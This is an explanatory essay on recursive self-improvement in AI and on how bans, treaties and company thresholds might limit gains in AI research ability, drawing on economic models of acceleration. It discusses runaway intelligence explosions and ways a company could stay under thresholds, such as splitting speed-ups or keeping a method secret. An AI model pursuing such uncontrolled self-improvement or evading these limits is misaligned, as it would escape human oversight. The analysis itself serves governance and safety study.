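# Should a ban on self-improving AI target AI research ability?

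## What separates AI that helps research from AI that becomes a better researcher?

Recursive self-improvement happens when an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then helps build one better still. It was a thought experiment for decades, but in 2026 the companies behind the most capable models began to report early signs of it in their own work. Some proposals to restrict AI would now forbid it. Almost any useful software helps AI research a little, so a ban must define what it covers. One option is to ban only gains in a model's own ability to do AI research, on the argument that only these gains feed back to speed up the next round of AI development.

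### How a model gets better

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text and performs tasks well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Both need specialised chips, and "compute" usually means the amount of calculation those chips perform.

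Work on a new frontier model (one near the best in the world) starts with ideas, such as a different network design, a different mixture of training text, or a different way to reward good answers. Engineers turn these ideas into code and test them, often on small models. The computing power used for these tests is called experimental compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. The ideas that work go into the long final training run, along with the data the company has prepared. Evaluators then test the resulting model, and its failures lead to new ideas.

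A company can improve its models by buying more compute or by getting more out of the compute it has. Algorithmic efficiency measures the second, and it rises when a model needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

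Capability itself is harder to measure. A general capability index combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. The most relevant here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on it than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The other common measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude's was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Both measures lean towards work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

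AI now takes part in most of these steps, though unevenly. The fullest company account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026). By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It could match or beat skilled people at running experiments that someone else had specified. People were still better at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, a skill known as research taste.

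### Three cases and a test

Suppose one AI finds a drug candidate, and another rewrites a piece of training code so that it runs twice as fast. A third finds a training method that makes its successor a better AI researcher, such as a new set of practice problems from which the next model learns to tell which experiments are promising.

All of these are AI doing research. They differ in whether the AI's findings enable its successor to contribute more to the next round of AI research, with staff and chips held fixed.

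For the drug candidate, the answer is no. The molecule may save lives and make large profits, but it doesn't change how the next model learns. The reason for holding chips fixed is that those profits could buy more chips, and more chips make better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this route in their model, from AI capability through economic output and back to compute. The feedback loop is real, but any profitable use of AI can feed it, and they expect it to run more slowly than the loop through research itself. Holding staff fixed likewise excludes gains from hiring.

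The training method passes because the successor it produces is a better researcher. The next round of research then starts from a higher level and may find an even better method. This is the simplest form of the recursive loop, where better AI speeds up AI research and that research produces better AI.

The faster code is harder to classify. The AI that wrote it is no better at research than before. If the company trains a successor exactly as planned, the successor arrives sooner but is no better than it would have been. But the company can instead put the saved chip time into a longer training run or more experiments, which may produce a somewhat better researcher. How much better depends on the code's share of the training computation. If the code accounts for a tenth of it, doubling the code's speed saves 5%. If the code accounts for all of it, algorithmic efficiency in effect doubles,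 which is equivalent to seven or eight months of progress at the tripling per year that Cunningham and colleagues assume. They also point out that such gains are limited, since code that already reaches half of its maximum efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most.

With every model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and should not be read as a real-world training speedup.

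Each piece of faster code is an example of the awkward case. But the climb from 3 to 52 shows a rise in one component of AI research ability, because successive models got better at something AI researchers do in their jobs.

A narrow skill gain, by contrast, improves a model at some task without making it a better AI researcher. A model that got better only at proposing molecules would be an example. Real gains may not be so easy to separate. Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar line in their model, between capabilities that feed back into better algorithms and capabilities that only affect the wider economy, but they call this clean division "a strong simplification". They think it plausible that an acceleration would include much of mathematics and coding along with algorithm design, because all of these are easy to check.

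### Doing research, getting better at it, and accelerating

In public debate about self-improving AI, people often conflate how much research work AI does, how good each new model is at research, and how fast AI progresses overall, though each can change without the others.

AI can do more work without the models improving, since a company can run more copies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Better models and heavier use surely each account for some of that growth, but the figure does not show how much each contributed. Anthropic's figure of 80% of merged code has the same limitation.

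Showing that research ability is rising requires giving different models the same task. The speedup test does this for optimising code. To test judgement, Favaro and Clark took 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had chosen badly, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This rise is evidence that the models improved, but the 64% does not show that they have better judgement than the researchers, because the test used only moments when the researcher had made a mistake. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

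Later evidence is mixed in the same way. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to the old ones. One of the added tasks was to design new AI evaluations, which METR's staff ordinarily do themselves. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

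Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim. It means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central finding, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. By the same summary, AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

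Even if the pace of progress did double, that does not mean the acceleration is self-sustaining, because outside inputs were also growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two to three times a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3 times a year. AI could be responsible for most of a speed-up that would still fade if the supply of new chips stopped. Tom Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the assessment moved him strongly towards thinking that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately towards thinking that progress will then keep accelerating, since a shortage of compute for experiments could still get in the way.

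### From Good's argument to the definitions of 2026

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Although the machine would also be superb at chemistry, the argument depends only on its ability to design machines, which makes the passage an early version of the case for singling out research ability. But "unquestionably" is too strong because, as Cunningham and colleagues object, better machines need not bring an explosion if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

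The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it in writings of 2001 and 2008 and may have coined it. Yudkowsky was already concerned with the difference between improving and getting better at improving, and used the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they do the same thing faster. Running the compiler on itself produces a faster compiler that makes the same optimisations. Even if the extra speed let it find a few more optimisations each time, a first gain of 20% would grow to 24%, then 24.8%, and level off at 25%. Yudkowsky's other example was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980 and that could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules. It became champion at a war game, but its improvements then stopped producing further improvements.

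Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the literature in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, offering definitions, classifying the types of self-improving software and analysing their computational limits. The term "recursive self-improvement" was used mostly by specialists until 2026, when companies adopted it and its meaning began to shift.

In May of that year, the research agenda of The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, described signs of AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called recursive self-improvement. A month later, Favaro and Clark reserved the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point. OpenAI reported early signs of recursive self-improvement in its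 existing systems. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports sceptics' objection that agents that write code on an engineer's instructions are a long way from agents that run the whole process.

Scholars have not agreed on a definition either. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term "very inclusively", covering cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fade. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to avoid the term and define its parts. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's current outputs become its later inputs, as happens with most technologies. "R&D automatability" means that AI could make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. Self-sustaining acceleration is a separate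 condition, and an intelligence explosion, in their strict sense, requires capabilities to reach infinity in finite time.

The scope of a ban depends largely on which of these meanings it uses. A ban on recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense would cover an engineer who lets Claude fix a bug in training code. In Favaro and Clark's sense, it would cover nothing that any company has yet built, and a laboratory could avoid it for a long time by keeping a few people to choose the experiments. A limit on AI research ability would fall between these. It could apply well before full automation without covering the drug candidate or most everyday uses of AI, provided that someone can tell when a new model is a better AI researcher than the last.

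## What would proposals and company rules prohibit?

None of the rules proposed so far uses gains in AI research ability as its limit. Some would forbid an activity, such as using one AI to build another. Others limit what a model can do, how fast AI progresses, or how much computing power goes into a model. A company can often comply with one kind of rule while doing what another kind was written to stop. The bans are all still proposals, and the companies' thresholds are their own policies.

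### Bans on an activity

The plainest ban comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI*, submitted to the US government in March 2025, has the shortest wording, which says AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems ...". A new federal regulator would enforce this, even against models too small to need a licence under the rest of the scheme.

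Taken literally, the sentence is broad enough to cover a coding assistant that fixes a bug in a chess program, since the assistant has improved another AI system. The word "particularly" emphasizes AI that people did not write by hand, but it doesn't limit the rule to such AI.

The plan behind the submission, ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (October 2024), is more careful. It applies the ban only to "found systems", which developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them line by line. ControlAI's founder explained the boundary in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. For Miotti, the clear case to prevent is GPT-4 helping "considerably" with the development of GPT-5. The ban would not cover handwritten code that optimises other handwritten code, or an AI that transcribes a meeting about AI development. Miotti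 also excludes AI used to design chips, although better chips speed up AI development too.

An OpenAI researcher who asks a language model for code and uses it to improve the company's systems falls somewhere in between. Miotti called this a spectrum, with the danger rising as people delegate more to the machine, and expected companies to write protocols and courts to settle the edge cases. That would leave a lot to courts, because by mid-2026 this edge case had become the normal way of working at Anthropic, where Claude was writing most of the merged code.

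Miotti argues that every other limit on AI depends on the ban, because any restrictions a government places on AI systems won't hold for long if the systems can redesign themselves or each other faster than people can follow. Some readers of the online announcement of *A Narrow Path* were unconvinced. One thought that the ban would address few additional threats, and that it would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. One of the plan's authors replied that the found-systems definition confines the ban to a very small subset of AI activities. A reader responded that the definition seems to cover nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT.

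The critic has the stronger argument. The definition excludes most software but hardly any modern AI, so the word "considerably" has to narrow it further, and nobody has defined that word. Someone drafting a statute would have to define it. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* reports that the group has written draft bills for the UK and the US.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued an earlier and softer statement from Beijing in March 2024. One of its red lines is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". Improving itself includes building new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The statement has no legal force, and a laboratory can easily meet its condition by having people approve the work and take some part in it. In practice, the red line forbids something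 close to recursive self-improvement in Favaro and Clark's strict sense.

### A treaty that restricts research by topic

The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a coalition led by the United States and China. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and offer the text as an example for negotiators to start from.

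Most of the treaty concerns chips and the size of training runs, but Article VIII restricts research itself. It covers only research that would "materially advance toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence, or would make the treaty harder to verify. The article lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation needed
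- ways of training AI across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or of evading the treaty's computing thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The treaty therefore restricts chip design, which Miotti would leave unrestricted. It permits and encourages work on specific applications that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", and names drug discovery, medical diagnostics and materials science as examples.

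A technical body would sort restricted research into a controlled category, which states must monitor, and a banned one. States must not fund, teach, publish or host banned research. The body could redraw the categories as the technology changes. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under that act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. They note that American courts have never settled whether that doctrine is constitutional.

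Unlike ControlAI's ban, the treaty applies to research no matter who does it, so a person could violate it without using a computer. It also differs by restricting research that advances general capability, which is broader than AI research ability. A training method that made models better at law, medicine and engineering, but no better at AI research, could still be restricted.

Enforcement would also rely on monitoring people, including by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues argue that this might be feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But an AI agent running experiments has no employer to report and cannot usefully be interviewed. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem. They thought the AIs of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to advance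 superintelligence much by doing research, so the treaty could concentrate on training. Once an AI can substantially automate AI development, they write, the rules must govern how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. It is much harder to verify that an existing model is not doing forbidden research than that nobody is training a new one.

### A ceiling on computing power

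In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that once AI systems are as competent as human AI researchers at doing AI research, they will cross a critical threshold and probably set off runaway growth in capability. This recursive loop is central to the danger he describes, but he proposes no rule about research ability. He calls for hard caps on the computation used to train AI and on the computation used to run it, so that systems become neither too powerful nor too fast.

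The rest of the proposal varies developers' liability with the kind of system they build. Aguirre describes dangerous AI as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers of systems that combine all three would be strictly liable for harm, meaning they would pay even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would get a safe harbour from strict liability. The developer of a very good AI researcher that worked on nothing else, and only on instruction, might therefore escape the heaviest liability, because the system would lack generality and autonomy.

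The essay is a recommendation, but its companion website, Keep the Future Human, describes how the caps could become law. An international agency would agree on limits with the signatory states, and each state would give them legal force. The rule accounts for progress in AI research only by letting the agency lower a limit to compensate for algorithms that have already improved. The MIRI treaty and ControlAI's licensing scheme also contain computing thresholds, alongside their other rules.

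### The companies' own thresholds

The companies come closer to naming research ability. The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous capability, including AI self-improvement. OpenAI used to treat self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy. It separated the two because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and could do irreversible harm.

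OpenAI's framework sets two levels. A model reaches the High level when its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security controls, but reaching High does not by itself restrict the model's release or use in research.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level when it can fully automate AI research and development, as shown by either of two signs. The early sign is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The late sign is a full generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, every four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months. At this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards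 and security controls that would meet the Critical standard.

If "several months" means three, OpenAI would go through about three generations of models before the late sign appeared. The early sign is meant to prevent that delay, but it depends on judging whether an agent is superhuman at research, and the mixed results on research taste in 2026 suggest that this judgement could be contentious. The decision would also stay inside the company, where an internal group advises, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result.

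Anthropic's equivalent is a threshold for automated research in key domains, including AI. In June 2026 the company decided that Claude Mythos 5 was below it, because the model could not replace senior researchers and Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

The second of these grounds looks less secure since METR's October assessment, which found roughly a doubling and attributed most of it to AI. AI alone may not have doubled the pace, though. If it caused three quarters of a rise from 1 to 2, for example, it would have brought the pace to 1.75 by itself, just short of a doubling. METR's plausible range for AI's contribution includes values above and below a doubling. The same acceleration would fall far short of OpenAI's late sign, which requires a factor of five.

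Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, has separate levels for acceleration and automation, which OpenAI's Critical level combines. The acceleration level applies when the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The automation level applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. This second level resembles what Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatability. A company could reach the automation level and see little acceleration if, for example, it had no spare chips for the automated researchers' experiments.

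Another difficulty with a threshold based on speed is that people disagree about how fast AI is improving. In August 2026, Anthropic's benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. The comparison comes from a report on automated AI research by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington.

These thresholds have a little legal backing. IFP explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks covering the models they use internally. Neither law requires them to disclose anything specific to automated AI research, so the companies still set their own thresholds.

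### "Pacing" automated research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As IFP reads it, the letter rests on the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would bring serious risks, and that having the option to pace it is a good response. The signatories don't argue for these claims in detail, and they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

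IFP tries to define "pace," which could mean almost anything from a reporting rule to a moratorium. Pacing would begin by specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. If an activity crossed its threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as spreading existing AI through the economy or doing research that makes models safer or helps society withstand new capabilities.

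Like ControlAI's rule, this one restricts activities, but it would let research continue. IFP stresses that a paced form of automated research might still improve AI much faster than today, provided that it avoided the most dangerous jumps. The definition does not set thresholds. IFP leaves open whether to restrict activities above a certain speed or those aimed at particular capabilities, and wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI, to work this out with companies and outside experts. IFP does not claim that the automation of AI research yet justifies using such a scheme.

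The report also describes a federal bill that does name research ability. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require companies to report an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research, development, evaluation or engineering. It would not prohibit anything. "Materially accelerate" is a low threshold compared with those in the company frameworks, and today's best models might well meet it. But "unprompted" could exempt nearly all of them, because AI agents at these companies mostly do research they have been told to do.

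| Text | What it names | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Activity: AI improving other AI | Recommendation to the US government |
| Beijing statement | Activity: self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Scientists' statement |
| Scher and colleagues | Activity: research on certain topics; also computing power | Draft treaty |
| Aguirre | Computing power, for training and for running AI | Recommendation in an essay |
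| OpenAI, High | Capability | Company policy; triggers stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Capability or speed of progress | Company policy; triggers a halt |
| Anthropic | Capability and speed of progress | Company policy; Mythos 5 judged to be below it |
| Google DeepMind | Capability and speed of progress, as separate levels | Company policy |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Capability | Bill in Congress; reporting only |
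| July 2026 letter | Speed of progress | Open letter |
| IFP | Activity, with thresholds still to be set | Recommendation in a report |

### Three cases under four definitions

ControlAI's ban, Article VIII of the MIRI treaty, OpenAI's Critical level and Aguirre's compute caps differ widely in practice, as the drug candidate, the faster training code and the better training method show.

| Definition | Drug candidate | Training code that runs twice as fast | Method that makes the next model a better AI researcher |
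|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's account of ControlAI's ban | Allowed | Depends on whether the help is "considerable" | Forbidden |
| Scher and colleagues, Article VIII | Allowed | Depends on how much computation it saves | Restricted if the gain is significant |
| OpenAI, Critical | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Below the threshold, unless the next model is superhuman at research or progress speeds up fivefold |
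| Aguirre's caps | Allowed if the AI stays under the caps | Allowed if the AI stays under the caps | Allowed if the AI stays under the caps |

The first three would clearly allow the drug candidate, but a compute cap might not. If training the model that proposed the molecule took more computation than the cap allows, the developer could not lawfully have trained it, whatever its purpose.

The answers for the faster code depend on details that the texts leave open. The code may run twice as fast because it keeps the chips busier, so that training takes half the time but the same number of operations. Or it may reach the same result with half the operations. Article VIII restricts only dramatic reductions in the "computational resources" needed to develop a system, which could mean chip time or operations. Doubling the efficiency of the whole training process is less than a typical year's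 gain from better algorithms, so the treaty's technical body might reasonably allow it or only monitor it. Under a compute cap that counts operations, keeping the chips busier makes no difference, but halving the operations leaves room for a more capable model.

ControlAI's answer also depends on whether a regulator judges speed-ups individually or together. One speed-up of this size might not count as considerable help with the next model, but fifty smaller ones together surely would. A company could still reasonably claim that each was minor when it made it.

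The definitions differ most over the better training method. If an AI found the method, it is close to Miotti's own example of what the ban should stop. If a person devised the same practice problems and used them in the same way, ControlAI's rule would not apply, even though the next model would be just as good a researcher. Article VIII would treat the two discoveries alike, but its test is whether the method raises general capability enough, so it might not cover a modest gain confined to research ability.

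OpenAI's Critical level would most likely not cover the method either, because it depends on a model's ability and not on how much the model improves on the last one. A company could find ten such methods, each making the next model a better researcher, and stay below the threshold until the tenth. A model might reach the High level along the way, but that would only require the company to guard it more closely.

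A method that produces a better AI researcher from the same amount of computation would be legal under a compute cap, and unusually valuable. Aguirre's agency could respond by lowering the cap, but only after learning that the method existed, and a company that found it would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

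## Why might research ability compound when other skills do not?

Miotti and Aguirre both treat the recursive loop as central to the danger from AI, although they would restrict it in different ways. In economists' models of this loop, research ability can compound because it helps produce more of itself, whereas skill at finding drugs does not. But in these models each improvement to AI also tends to be harder to find than the last, which works against compounding. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

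### Ideas that get harder to find

The starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it relates the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) to the amount of research effort (L):

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team makes progress at half its former rate once efficiency has doubled. The exponent λ measures how well research divides among people working at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

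With a fixed staff, growth slows as efficiency rises. AI research has already used up some of its easiest gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of discoveries that can't be made again, removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A field like this can keep growing steadily only if it keeps adding researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern.

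The ratio λ ÷ β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice. If r is 0.5, effort has to double twice for efficiency to double once. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual way to estimate r, which is to compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If algorithms have improved faster, r is probably above 1.

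A high r does not by itself make progress accelerate. If people do the research and their number stays fixed, progress slows even when r is 3. The threshold at 1 matters only once better AI adds to the research effort.

### What changes when AI does the research

Suppose AI now does all of the research. The effort available depends on how many chips are running AI researchers and on how much research each chip yields. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers, so

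L = chips × A

Putting this into the first equation gives

growth rate of A = δ × chips^λ × A^(λ − β)

With chips held fixed, only the last term changes. If r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with every gain in efficiency. If r is below 1, it falls, and if r is exactly 1, it stays constant.

Doubling research effort doubles efficiency r times, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort that the chips can supply. If r is above the threshold of 1, each doubling of effort therefore leads to more than one further doubling.

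Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) calculates the ratio of the time each doubling of efficiency takes to the time the previous one took. In the simple case where experiments do not hold research back, this ratio is 2^(λ × (1/r − 1)). If nothing is lost from working in parallel, λ is 1, and the ratio is about 0.89 for an r of 1.2 and about 1.19 for an r of 0.8. The table shows how these ratios compound over ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency, when the first doubling takes six months.

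| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1.0 | The same length | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 months | 3 years |

Losses from parallel work weaken the acceleration but don't change the threshold for it. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.94 times as long as the last.

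If the doublings in the bottom row kept shortening at that rate forever, infinitely many of them would fit into 55 months. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Each trip around the loop takes time, because someone or something has to design, train and test the next system, and Ord shows that efficiency can reach infinity only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He thinks it more plausible that growth would speed up until the loop could get no shorter, stay fast but steady for a while, and then level off. Forethought's 2025 model also includes a ceiling, with r falling as software approaches it. An r above 1 therefore implies that progress would accelerate for a time, but it doesn't determine how far progress would go.

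The derivation also assumes that research needs only thinking. Epoch AI warns in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that the simple model overstates the case if experiments need a lot of computing power no matter how efficient the software becomes.

### More researchers or better ones?

The equation L = chips × A assumes that the chips can run a growing number of AI researchers, each about as able as before, and this assumption matters for a ban. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a rough lower bound, since the AI could also work on making its successors smarter. The model includes AI research ability only as a precondition, because the AI must already be able to do the job.

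Algorithmic efficiency (A) usually refers to the computation needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on the computation needed to run one. The simple model also assumes that both kinds of efficiency improve together, which may not be true.

Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from capability. The standard approach implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power yields on the tasks it can do.

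Self-sustaining acceleration then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the pace of research is still limited by the tasks that people have to do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks with an automated workforce no larger than before. In the long run, the slower of the two limits the pace of research, however much the other improves.

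Tadepalli concludes that a government trying to slow AI should prioritize efficiency, which seems to be closer to its threshold. This is compatible with targeting research ability, because Tadepalli's "efficiency" includes doing a task better as well as more cheaply. An AI that became better than the best people at choosing research directions would count as more efficient, not more capable. So a ban on gains in AI research ability would cover a good part of both efficiency and capability.

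A ban that targets AI research ability would miss methods that make an equally good AI researcher cheaper to run. This gap matters because in the simple model all growth comes from making researchers cheaper. But in Tadepalli's model, a strict enough limit on the share of tasks AI can do would prevent self-sustaining acceleration no matter how cheap the researchers became, because people would remain the bottleneck.

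### Skills inside and outside the loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask more directly which skills must be in the loop. They diagram AI development as arrows from inputs to outputs and give each arrow an elasticity, the percentage change in the output caused by a one percent change in the input. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it.

Suppose that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by m percent, and that a 1% rise in capability raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by n percent. With staff and chips fixed, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

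(1 − β) + m × n > 1

The first term, from Jones, is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. The second is the feedback loop through AI. The condition simplifies to m × n > β, meaning the feedback from better AI has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the fully automated case above, m × n equals λ, and the condition is again r > 1. But m × n could also exceed β while people are still doing part of the work.

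Cunningham and colleagues then split capability into narrow capability, which contributes to better algorithms, and broad capability, which produces economic output. In their model, better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability helps improve the algorithms further. The condition for acceleration therefore stays the same, except that m and n now describe only narrow capability.

If, for illustration, β is 0.8, m is 1 and n is 0.9, the product of m and n is 0.9, which exceeds β, so progress accelerates. If the model became ten times better at proposing drug candidates, the product would not change. But if n fell to 0.56, the product would fall below β, and progress would slow down even as the model's other skills kept improving.

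The formal case for a targeted ban is that, in this model, keeping m × n below β would prevent self-sustaining acceleration without restricting anything else that AI does. A regulator could lower m with a capability limit, which keeps an AI system from acquiring research ability, or lower n with a use limit, which leaves the ability in the system but blocks or degrades its use.

The model also allows for an acceleration that the public would hardly notice. If broad skills depend on scarce data, such as records of how real organisations work, better algorithms may improve them less and less. An AI could then become superhuman at improving algorithms while its medical or legal work improved slowly, and a regulator watching only the wider economy might miss the acceleration.

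This argument depends on a clean division between the two kinds of capability, which Cunningham and colleagues introduce as a simplification. Skill at finding bugs is useful to both a hospital and an AI company, so it belongs to both kinds, and limiting it would also hurt the hospital. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that a narrow system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would then improve broad skills as well. In their model, a skill with no path back into AI research cannot drive the loop when chips are fixed, but we can't tell from the model which real skills lack such a path.

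### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Above 1, the outbreak grows. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for gains in AI's research capability:

reproduction number = recursive gain × surviving share ÷ hardening

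Recursive gain is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way. The surviving share is the fraction of that benefit that carries through development into the next system. Hardening is the rate at which further progress gets more difficult. If the result of combining these is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect shrinks with each cycle.

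In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, the recursive gain is 3, half of it survives, and hardening is 2, which gives a reproduction number of 0.75. As AI improves, the surviving share rises to about 0.88 while hardening rises only to 2.5, so the number climbs to just over 1. Later, hardening exceeds the surviving gain and the number falls below 1 again. The loop amplifies itself only while the number is above 1, but the AI keeps the ability it gained.

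The surviving share puts more emphasis than the other models on whether an AI's good ideas improve its successor. A good idea has no such effect if it fails evaluation, nobody has time to test it, or the company leaves it out of the training run. Human involvement does not necessarily lower the share. A laboratory whose staff quickly review and adopt good suggestions could have a higher share than a fully automated one whose results mostly fail.

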